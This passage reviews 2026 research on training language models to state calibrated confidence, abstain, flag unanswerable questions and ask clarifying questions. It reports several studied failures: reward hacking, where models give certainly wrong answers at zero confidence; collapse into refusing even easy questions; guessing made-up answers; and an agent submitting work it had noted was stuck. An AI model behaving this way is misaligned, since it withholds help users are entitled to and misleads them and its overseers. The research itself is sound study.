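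The second term is smallest when q = p, so the model gets the most reward by stating its confidence honestly. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In theory, honest confidence therefore doesn't reduce accuracy.

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get the best possible score, 0, every time by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, confirmed that models learn to do this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several sets of mathematics and reading questions. Its accuracy on easy mathematics problems reached 95% with a right-or-wrong reward but was 0.03% with only a Brier penalty.

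The balance between the two terms matters too. If the Brier penalty counts double, an answer with an honestly stated confidence of p earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model does better by giving up on such questions. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, doubling the penalty cut accuracy on the hard questions from 21.0% to 9.6%. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero. By the end of training, models trained with rewards of this kind sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

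Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking because they want the model to try every question. Someone who wanted the model to abstain when it is less than 50% confident might welcome some of it. But the collapse on mathematics shows that it can go much too far, since the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward got about half of the easier problems in that set right.

### Gains and costs up to late 2026

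RLCR worked well in its first tests. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the six other sets, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 for ordinary RLVR. Its accuracy was 62.1%, less than a percentage point below RLVR's. The corresponding ECE figures for the mathematics model were 0.10 and 0.25. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since the HotpotQA model still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip its analysis of uncertainty.

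Calibration errors are still large outside the training domain, where an ECE of 0.21 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 21 percentage points on average. The model's confidences could also be inconsistent across attempts. When it gave different answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

Later studies found a larger loss of accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 mathematics examination, while the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward scored 40.0%. The examination has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. Across all five mathematics tests, the loss was 0.9 points when both models had to state a confidence. In Lee and Lee's tests, RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics accuracy by less than a point but lowered the distilled Llama's by more than 7.

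Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident model, right answers tend to be more confident than wrong ones, so reinforcing them raises confidence when calibration requires lowering it. Their derivation holds the accuracy target fixed, so it omits the effect of rising accuracy, which also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. To resolve the conflict, they reward the answer and the confidence separately, applying each reward only to its own tokens. The confidence reward depends on both whether the answer was right and how many of the eight attempts at the question were right. The resulting model averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five tests with an ECE of 0.128, slightly better than RLCR on both measures.

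This method isn't a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out, because it penalizes the absolute difference instead of its square. Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones earns the most reward on average by always stating a confidence of 0.8.

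Lee and Lee instead ask the model to state a second confidence in its reasoning. They penalize a high value when the answer is wrong and a mismatch between the two confidences when it is right. On unfamiliar subjects, ECE fell to 0.16 to 0.19 for their three models, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 for RLCR. Accuracy on mathematics was within half a point of ordinary RLVR for the two Qwen models and 2.8 points lower for the Llama model.

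For Qwen2.5-7B, however, AUROC on unfamiliar subjects was still only 0.54. The model had learned to state lower confidence but not much about which of its answers were wrong, like the imaginary model that outputs 60% confidence every time. Qwen3-8B did better, at 0.69.

Two papers from September 2026 trace this weakness to how models state confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that models use only a few confidence values, and give the same ones to right and wrong answers, even after training with RLCR or Ma and colleagues' method. It replaces the written number with an internal readout that training can adjust directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also finds that models use only a few values, and adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning so that the model starts with a wider range. Both papers report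 better calibration with no loss of accuracy. The second paper's result needs independent confirmation, since a similar warm-up in Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiment lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

### Questions with no success rate

All these rewards compare the model's confidence with the result of checking its answer, so they require an answer key, just as RLVR does. Mei and colleagues study only questions with a definite true answer, and Tan and colleagues assume a well-defined set of correct answers.

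The train question with the missing distance has no correct arrival time, so the model's confidence has no success rate to match. A developer could mark every answer wrong, and RLCR would then train the model to say "3 p.m., confidence 0%". That answer is honest in a way, but the user wouldn't learn from it that the distance is missing. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should instead reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence. That reply can earn a reward only if the answer key contains it.

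Contested questions cause a different problem. If a model says with 70% confidence that voting should be compulsory, the number might mean that 70% of people agree, that experts lean that way, or that the arguments seem fairly strong. If the developer has stored "yes" or "no" as the reference answer to many such questions, the scoring rule defines the number as the chance that the model's answer matches the reference answer. A model could become perfectly calibrated in this sense by learning only how the people who wrote the reference answers tend to respond.

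## Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer could object that the bias toward determinate answers comes from scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, not from the checkable questions themselves. If so, the bias should disappear once "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer.

The simplest change is a three-way reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* and *TIAR* both set L to 1. With that value, the earlier group of eight answers (two right, five wrong and one abstention) now has a mean reward of −0.375.

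| Answers | Reward for each | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right | 1 | +1.375 | +2.75 |
| 5 wrong | −1 | −0.625 | −3.125 |
| 1 abstention | 0 | +0.375 | +0.375 |

This group now makes abstaining more probable, whereas it made attempts more probable under a right-or-wrong reward. The model also learns from questions it never answers correctly, if at least one of its eight answers is an abstention. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which questions those are, because the ordinary answer key identifies the wrong answers.

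Some methods adjust the credit for abstaining as the model changes. *TIAR* bases it on the share of the model's sampled answers that are right. Gao and colleagues let their model explore before calibrating its abstentions, because they found that a fixed three-way reward led the model to settle early into abstaining too much. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a 2025 paper on "reinforced hesitation" by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, which tried several fixed penalties. Under one penalty, the model abstained too much for a while and then recovered, but under a harsher one it ended up abstaining on everything.

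Another option is to state the required confidence in the prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. Kalai and colleagues proposed such prompts for testing models, but developers can also train with them. If developers vary the stated confidence from prompt to prompt, they train the model at several thresholds, and a user can choose one later.

Prompts of this kind don't work well with DeepSeek's usual formula, which divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, the division gives advantages of −1 and +1 whatever the penalty, so the model learns the same thing from a prompt that demands 50% confidence as from one that demands 90%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) leaves out the division for this reason, according to Bottman and Oblomkov.

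### A predicted threshold on school mathematics

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the three-way reward on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model. Their prompt asked for a number, or "I don't know" if the model was not sure. Before training, 70.1% of the model's attempts were right. An average attempt therefore earns the same as an abstention when

0.701 − 0.299 × L = 0, so L = 2.34

They predicted that the model would keep answering if the penalty was below 2.34 and stop answering if it was above. They trained it for 100 steps at each of four penalties, running the lowest and highest twice and the other two once.

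| Penalty L | Compared with 2.34 | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | a quarter | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 times | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | four times | 90% | 99% or more in both runs |

The untrained model abstained on 2% of the problems. At the highest penalty, the trained model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. But at the two lowest penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its earlier success rate made abstaining the better choice.

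Under Chow's rule, the model would decide problem by problem whether to answer, but the reward mostly changed its general willingness to answer. At a penalty of 2.9, the model was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the rest. Five out of eight is below the 75% accuracy required to answer, so it should have abstained on many more of the harder problems unless training had greatly improved its accuracy on them.

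### Why training moves the threshold

The prediction failed at a penalty of 2.9, where the model should have stopped answering. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering earned more than abstaining. Most of this gain came from solving problems better rather than skipping hard ones, since accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a low-penalty run where the model hardly ever abstained.

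At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but answering had a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when accuracy was above 90%. The model's answers disappeared from its training samples between steps 40 and 80, which left training with no answers to improve.

Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. The model abstains more often while its remaining answers improve, and it keeps answering if its success rate passes the required level before abstentions replace its answers. The initial success rate therefore predicts the outcome only when the penalty is well away from the threshold.

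They tested this explanation on the version of their logic task that rewards "derivable" without a proof. Bluffing is the safe reply in this version, because the honest verdict, "underivable", earns a reward only with a valid list of everything that can be derived. In half the runs, a checker rewarded honest verdicts only if the list was valid. In the other half, a lottery rewarded them at random, at a rate equal to the starting model's success rate. Honest verdicts earned the same average reward under both at first, but only the checker rewarded them more often as the lists improved.

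Nine pairs of runs started below the threshold, where bluffing earned more reward. With the checker, five models ended up mostly honest, two ended in between and two collapsed into bluffing. All nine lottery runs collapsed. In four checked runs just below the threshold, the model's rate of honest verdicts on underivable statements fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. This is good evidence that the honest verdict recovered because the models improved during training, at least in this task. The researchers did not run a lottery on the mathematics problems.

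If the race explains these outcomes, developers could start with a generous reward for attempts and cut it once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs that began this way ended with 78% to 82% honest verdicts, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that used the lower reward from the start. For abstention, the same schedule would mean starting with a small error penalty and raising it as accuracy improves, but these experiments haven't shown that this works.

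### What the tests on program correctness add

Every problem in the mathematics test had an answer, but Bottman and Oblomkov's code-reviewing task mixes correct programs with buggy ones. The reply "correct" always earns 0.3. The reply "buggy" earns a reward only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. The simple prediction, based only on the buggy programs, is that the model should keep reporting bugs if the success rate of its reports times their reward is more than 0.3.

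In training, however, when a bug report earned on average 1.25 times the reward for "correct", the share of buggy programs that two models identified fell at first from about 65% to 0% in one and 7% in the other. By the end of training, it had recovered only to 39% and 49%.

The correct programs caused the fall. On those programs "correct" is the right answer, and each time training reinforces it there, the model also becomes more likely to give that verdict on buggy programs. The researchers therefore add a term to the condition for bug reports to become more frequent:

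(success rate × reward for a valid bug report) ÷ reward for "correct" > 1 + κ

κ (kappa) is the strength of the pull from the correct programs relative to the push from the buggy ones, and the success rate gives most weight to programs on which the model's answers still vary. The researchers estimated κ from the models' gradients before training and got nearly 1, which almost doubles the reward that bug reports need. The pull weakens as the model comes to answer "correct" consistently for the correct programs, which explains why bug detection fell at first and later recovered.

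They checked this by training one model only on buggy programs, at the same 1.25 ratio. It identified 92% of the bugs after ten steps, with no initial fall. But after 30 steps it also called every correct program buggy, although it had judged 80% of them correctly before training.

A ratio of 2 worked better. One model's detection rate rose from 66% to 74%, while the other's stayed at about 65%. Neither model got worse at recognizing correct programs. A ratio of 3 produced the false bug reports described earlier. These results come from a single run per model, so the exact limits are uncertain.

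"This question cannot be answered" is also a verdict, right for some questions and wrong for others. A reward that makes models give it more often on flawed questions could make them give it more often on sound ones too. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a related side effect reported by Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), who studied models that agree too readily with false mathematical statements. After training that rewarded correct true-or-false verdicts, a model labeled 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

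### Collapse into constant abstention

In August 2026, Che and colleagues studied the shift toward always abstaining over thousands of training steps on factual questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions, with an error penalty high enough that answering everything would lose points on average. The model had to start each response with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could directly read its probability of answering.

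On 500 easy questions outside the training set, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The model kept answering the easy questions throughout. Learning to refuse hard questions had therefore made it stop answering easy ones, because the same parameters govern its willingness to answer both.

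It is less obvious why the model doesn't soon recover, since answering an easy question still earns more than refusing it. The push toward answering a question is proportional to

h(1 − h) × [p − (1 − p)L − β(v − v₀)]

where h is the probability of answering and p is the chance that the answer is right. The last term comes from the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In it, v and v₀ are the log-odds of answering now and at the start, and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers expect this penalty to pull a model back when it changes too much. But the factor h(1 − h) multiplies both the reward and the pull. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so both forces become about 250 times weaker.

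A model that has almost stopped answering easy questions can recover, but this can take a very long time. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering them stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps before returning to 1.0. The mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer.

The problem looks like progress on the usual training curve, because the average reward rises as the model stops answering. Under these conditions, a model that answers everything has a negative average reward, and one that refuses everything has a reward of 0.

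Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further error when nearly all the answers in a group are abstentions. If only one of 16 answers is an attempt, its advantage is +3.87 when right and −3.87 when wrong, whatever the penalty. On average, training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer set a penalty of 9 so that the model would answer only when that chance was at least 90%.

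Che and colleagues accept that the three-way rewards in *TruthRL* and *TIAR* reduced hallucination without runaway refusal, and point out that both used a penalty of 1. At that penalty, answering everything loses points overall only if the model is wrong more than half the time, and dividing by the standard deviation does not change this intended 50% threshold.

Bottman and Oblomkov's run with a penalty of 2.9 was another exception. Answering everything lost points at first, but the model improved quickly enough to keep answering. Che and colleagues' basic analysis doesn't cover this case because it holds the chance of being right fixed.

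### Moving the decision out of training

Che and colleagues address this by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and gives its confidence in each answer. After training, separate software withholds any answer whose confidence is below Chow's threshold, so the developer can change the threshold without retraining.

The reward combines correctness with the Brier score, as in Damani and colleagues' method, but correctness counts double. With equal weights, if a model is certain to be wrong and gives a confidence of 0, a slight rise in its accuracy barely changes its expected reward. The larger weight on correctness ensures that training rewards this early improvement.

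During training, the share of easy questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. At the end of the single 7-billion-parameter run, the software released 98% of the answers, and accuracy was 94%.

These confidences came from a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can write a reliable number in its reply. The earlier studies of stated confidence give some reason to doubt that it can, since models trained with similar rewards tended to use only a few values.

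A withheld answer also doesn't tell the user whether the model lacks a fact, the question lacks a fact, or the premise is false.

### Paying for the missing information

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for naming what is wrong with a question. One example question gives a positive number x that satisfies cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y. The reader can work out x, but the question never defines y. A model that abstains and asks for the range of x has noticed that something is wrong but has not identified the undefined y as the problem.

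Their reward depends on whether the training question has an answer:

| Reply | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | (impossible) |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the correct explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

Using the required format also earns a point. A small language model judges each explanation by comparing it with a stored reference explanation written by DeepSeek-V3.

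The scores in the left-hand column encourage guessing, which is strange for a method meant to reduce it. If a question has an answer, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. A made-up figure for the village council's spending on roads in 1911 would therefore score higher than "I don't know". The reward teaches a model to say when a question is flawed, but also to guess when the question is sound and the model doesn't know the answer.

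The researchers added the deduction because without it the model abstained too much. With it, though, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the model is fairly confident that the question is flawed. Suppose the model can always explain what is missing from a flawed question. It must then be more than 50% sure of a flaw if it has no chance of solving the question, and more than 67% sure if it is certain to solve any sound version.

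Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems from SUM, a collection by Song, Shi and Zhao. About 30% of these problems were unanswerable. Their main test has about 2,900 questions, and OpenAI's o4-mini judges the explanations.

| Version of the model | Right, answerable | "I don't know", answerable | "I don't know", unanswerable | Also explained the flaw |
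|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Before, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No deduction for a needless "I don't know" | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
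| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The full method clearly improved on the starting model, which had said "I don't know" twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. Reinforcement learning alone taught the model to abstain but seldom to explain why, probably because the model produced too few correct explanations for the reward to reinforce. The model learned to explain mostly through imitation, and removing the extra reward for a correct explanation lowered the share of flaws it explained by only about 5 percentage points.

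Including five examples in the prompt achieved much of the gain without any training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning when and how to use the required phrase. This is consistent with signs in Liu and colleagues' work that models don't fully use their ability to recognize flawed questions.

Liang and colleagues say that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the starting model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about 10 points more than the full method. The full method abstained on a fifth of the answerable questions, which probably explains much of the difference. Song, Shi and Zhao found a smaller loss, of 2 to 4 points, when they made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable.

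The main test also favours the method, because most of its questions come from the same collections as the imitation examples. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one outside test and from 82.3% to 91.4% on another.

The comparison models also provide some evidence about ordinary reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 abstained less often than the chat model DeepSeek-V3 on the unanswerable questions in all three tests. The gap was 6 points on the main test, 8 on SelfAware, and about 22 on AbstainQA, where R1 abstained on 9.1% of the questions and V3 on 31.2%. The two models share a base model but differ in several later stages of training, so RLVR may not be the only cause.

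### Abstention as another answer in the key

These experiments support much of the developer's objection. The same kind of automatic reward that removes abstention can also restore it, and can even teach a model to explain a missing fact. Training on checkable questions therefore doesn't have to produce a model that always answers.

But each method needs an answer key. A three-way reward needs one to determine which answers to penalize. Liang and colleagues also need a label that says whether each question has an answer, and a reference explanation for each one that doesn't. Che and colleagues' repair and the other rewards for honest confidence need an answer key too. In all of these methods, a program can score "I don't know" as right, or as better than a wrong answer.

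That is enough for the village ledger if someone has looked up the figure, and for the train with the missing distance if someone has labelled the question incomplete. It can still go wrong in practice. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 study of deductive reasoning in which "Unknown" was sometimes the correct answer. On one of the study's two tasks, a model trained with an ordinary outcome reward ended up always answering "Unknown".

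The Abstain-R1 method does not cover ambiguous requests. Liang and colleagues count a question as unanswerable only if its meaning is clear, and they exclude datasets that consist mainly of deliberately vague questions. "I don't know" would be an odd reply to a vague question, because the missing information is what the user meant.

Contested questions are even harder to handle with a three-way reward. Suppose a developer stores "yes" as the answer to "Should voting be compulsory?" A "yes" then earns 1 point, a "no" loses 1, and abstaining scores somewhere in between, so training still pushes the model toward "yes".

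The developer could instead label the question "unanswerable". The model would then earn full marks for "I don't know", even if it could explain the main arguments and why people disagree about them. Grading against a reference explanation such as "people hold different values" would reward a slightly fuller answer, but would still treat one account of the disagreement as correct.

Someone also has to decide which questions get that label. Asked "Do minimum wages reduce employment?", one economist may think the evidence has settled it, another that the answer depends on the level of the wage and the local labour market, and a third that the question is too vague to answer. Labelling the question "answerable" or "unanswerable" means taking a side. Liang and colleagues' imitation examples include questions on ethics, which required the same decision before training.

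## Asking what the user meant or assuming it

When a request is vague, the person who sent it can usually supply what is missing, so the model can ask.

"When did *The Office* end?" is ambiguous in intent, like the question about the quickest way to Cambridge. It could refer to the British series, which ended in 2003, or the American one, which ended in 2013. Other requests have a clear meaning but lack context. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) gives the example "Give me some gift ideas", which leaves out the recipient and the budget.

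Ambiguity in a question is a different problem from a model's lack of knowledge. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) write that ambiguity calls for a clarifying question or abstention, while missing knowledge calls for hedging, using a tool or improving the model. They also point out that two readings of a question can have the same answer. The same building may be the world's tallest whether the user measures to the highest occupied floor or to the tip, in which case the model can answer without knowing which they meant.

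A model can respond to an ambiguous request in four ways:

| Response | Reply to "When did *The Office* end?" |
|---|---|
| Assume silently | "In 2013." |
| State the assumption | "In 2013, if you mean the American version." |
| Answer each reading | "The British version ended in 2003 and the American one in 2013." |
| Ask | "Do you mean the British or the American version?" |

Answering both readings is probably best here, since it takes one sentence. It works less well when there are many readings or each answer takes a lot of work. A coding agent, for example, can't usefully build six versions of a program.

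### What a question is worth

Suppose 70% of the people who send a certain request mean one thing and 30% mean another. A response is worth 1 to the user if it addresses what they meant and 0 otherwise. Answering a clarifying question takes time and patience, which reduces that value by c. If the model assumes the more common meaning, the user gets 0.7 on average. If it asks, the user gets 1 − c, so asking is better when c is below 0.3. In general, a question is worth asking if c is less than the chance that the model's best guess is wrong.

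The limit rises when mistakes do harm. If acting on the wrong reading harms the user by an amount H, for example because the model deletes the wrong files, asking is worthwhile whenever c is below 0.3 × (1 + H). The limit is lower for a model that can't make good use of the reply. If a model responds correctly only half the time, even when it knows which reading the user meant, it should ask only if c is below 0.15.

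Stating the assumption changes the comparison because a user who meant something else can say so. If needing a correction lowers the value of a reply by d, a stated assumption is worth 1 − 0.3d on average. The table uses c = 0.1, d = 0.2 and e = 0.05, where e is the value lost by having to read a second answer. Its last column gives the average reward when training allows only one reply and the answer key follows the common reading 70% of the time.

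| Response | Value to the user | In this example | Right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume silently | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| State the assumption | 1 − 0.3d | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| Answer both readings | 1 − e | 0.95 | usually 0 |
| Ask | 1 − c | 0.90 | 0 |

Assuming a meaning without saying so is the worst reply for the user, but no other reply gets a higher reward. The checker evaluates only the final answer, so stating the assumption doesn't increase the reward. A checker designed to accept one value will usually reject an answer that gives two.

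Asking earns 0 because training stops before the user can respond. If a user replied and the checker graded the model's next answer, asking would earn 1 with the same answer key, while assuming would still earn 0.7. But unless questions were penalized, the model would gain by asking whenever it had any doubt.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested separately whether models recognize ambiguity and whether they act on it. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries in which annotators had identified the ambiguous ones and written out their possible readings. Of the 1,000 questions, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each.

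In one test, ten models answered the questions, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, recorded whether each reply asked for clarification. In another, the researchers gave the same models a definition of ambiguity and had them label each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Labelled ambiguous questions "ambiguous" | Labelled clear questions "ambiguous" | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions |
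|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

(An appendix lists 4.5 versions of the two Claude models, so it is uncertain which versions produced these figures.)

The models almost never asked what the user meant. But the evidence that they knew a question was ambiguous is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen2.5-14B labelled clear questions ambiguous about as often as ambiguous ones, so its labels are almost no evidence of whether a particular question is ambiguous. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. Even for them, the labelling prompt was a hint that a question might be ambiguous, as in Liu and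 colleagues' tests.

The first test may also make the models look worse than they are. The researchers told the models to answer and counted any reply without a clarifying question or a refusal as a direct answer. A reply that gave the dates for both versions of *The Office* would therefore count as a direct answer, just as "In 2013" would.

Su and Cardie then repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked on 2.4% of ambiguous questions, down from 4.9%. GPT-4o became less likely to label both clear and ambiguous questions as ambiguous, and its rate for the ambiguous ones fell from 80.3% to 62.4%. Models seem more likely to treat a question as answerable when they have a relevant passage, even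 if it supports only one of several readings.

The paper suggests that models don't express uncertainty because training rewards replies that human raters find helpful. It doesn't test this explanation or include any reasoning models. But its results show that RLVR can't be the only reason models rarely ask what the user meant. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 came out before the first commercial reasoning models, and they asked for clarification on only 0.2% and 0.5% of the ambiguous questions, respectively.

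### Coding agents that can ask a person

A wrong assumption can do much more harm when a model writes software than when it answers a trivia question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested four of the strongest models of early 2026 on 150 software tasks and 150 database queries. People had removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each. For one query, the model had to count "quick pit stops" in motor races without being told how short a quick stop is.

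The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague supplied a missing detail if the question was about one, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three attempts, first with every detail supplied and then when it had to ask for the missing ones. Recall is the share of missing details the agent obtained by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant.

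| Model and task | Solved, all details given | Solved, had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
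| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in solved tasks exaggerates the problem. An agent must obtain every missing detail to pass, so one with an independent 60% chance of obtaining each of four details would get all four only 13% of the time. The researchers also kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve by guessing. Recall is more informative, and by that measure the agents missed most of the gaps in the software tasks.

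These agents asked questions far more often than the models in Su and Cardie's study. They were also newer, had a tool for asking questions, and could discover gaps as they worked. When the researchers gave Claude the description of a database task but no access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

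In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions, reveals more over time and criticizes the work. This roughly halved the share of tasks that the strongest models completed. But missing information was rarely the only reason for failure, because the agents also introduced bugs and forgot earlier requirements. A lower score in a long conversation is therefore weak evidence of forced closure. *SWE-Clar* (2026) separately tests what an agent has learned about the client's requirements and whether its software works.

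A wrong assumption can also do more damage in a larger job. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) has agents build whole projects from scratch, and notes that a missing requirement there can affect the architecture and public interfaces rather than a single function or repair.

### Whether raters prefer direct answers

The way human raters compare replies may be another reason models seldom ask. In ordinary preference training, a rater chooses between two next replies without seeing how the conversation continues, so a clarifying question can look like a delay beside a confident answer that seems complete. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why models guess what users mean, though they call the idea speculation.

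Their remedy is to judge a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. They first trained three small models to write clarifying questions about factual queries. For each query, each model wrote six candidate questions. Simulated users, each with a different intended answer, replied to every candidate, and a model answered the original query for each user. The best candidate was the one that led to the intended answer for the most users. They then trained each model on pairs of better and worse candidates.

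For comparison, the researchers had a reward model rank the same candidates without seeing the later replies. It had learned from 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The scores below measure how well the final answers match those the users wanted, from 0 to 100:

| Base model | Before preference training | Ranked by single reply | Ranked by later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
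| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The later answer was clearly the better guide. The experiment shows that judging single replies is a poor way to pick out the useful ones. It doesn't show that raters prefer direct answers over questions, because every candidate was a question.

Other evidence on preference training is mixed. DeepSeek told its judge model to favour clarifying ambiguous requests. Preference training also made Tülu 3 abstain more often in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, which counted asking for a missing fact as abstaining. Raters' impatience may explain some of the reluctance to ask, but RLVR could also contribute. Preference training and RLVR both usually score a reply before the user can respond.

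Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version asked a clarifying question on 56% of queries and scored 24.3, while the model that always asked scored 32.8. Asking the same number of questions at random would have scored 23.4, so the model had learned little about when to ask.

The advantage of always asking may come partly from simulated users who knew the answer and gave hints, although the researchers discarded replies that stated it outright. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous queries, which should need no clarification. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general, but hints are a simpler explanation.

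### Rewarding questions that bring useful information

Information gain is a way to score a single question without waiting for the final answer. It compares how probable a model finds the correct answer before and after the user's reply:

information gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A vague question such as "Could you tell me more?" may get a reply that leaves the probability unchanged, so the gain is 0. A confusing reply that lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.25 gives a gain of about −0.18.

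Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use this measure in a training method called CIGAsk. One of their examples asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The training works as follows:

1. The model reads the query and either answers or asks up to three questions. GPT-4o plays the user and knows which year the user means.
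2. A frozen copy of the model calculates the information gain of each reply. The trainers cap the gain at 2 and multiply it by 0.3.
3. The final answer earns between 0 and 1, depending on how many words it shares with the reference answer.
4. A label says whether the query is ambiguous. Asking about an ambiguous query earns 0.3 and failing to ask loses 0.3. Asking about a clear query also loses 0.3, and answering it directly earns no bonus.

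The researchers use a frozen copy so that the scores don't shift as the model changes. When they used the changing model instead, its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on example conversations.

| Version | Answer score | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
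|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Original model, prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
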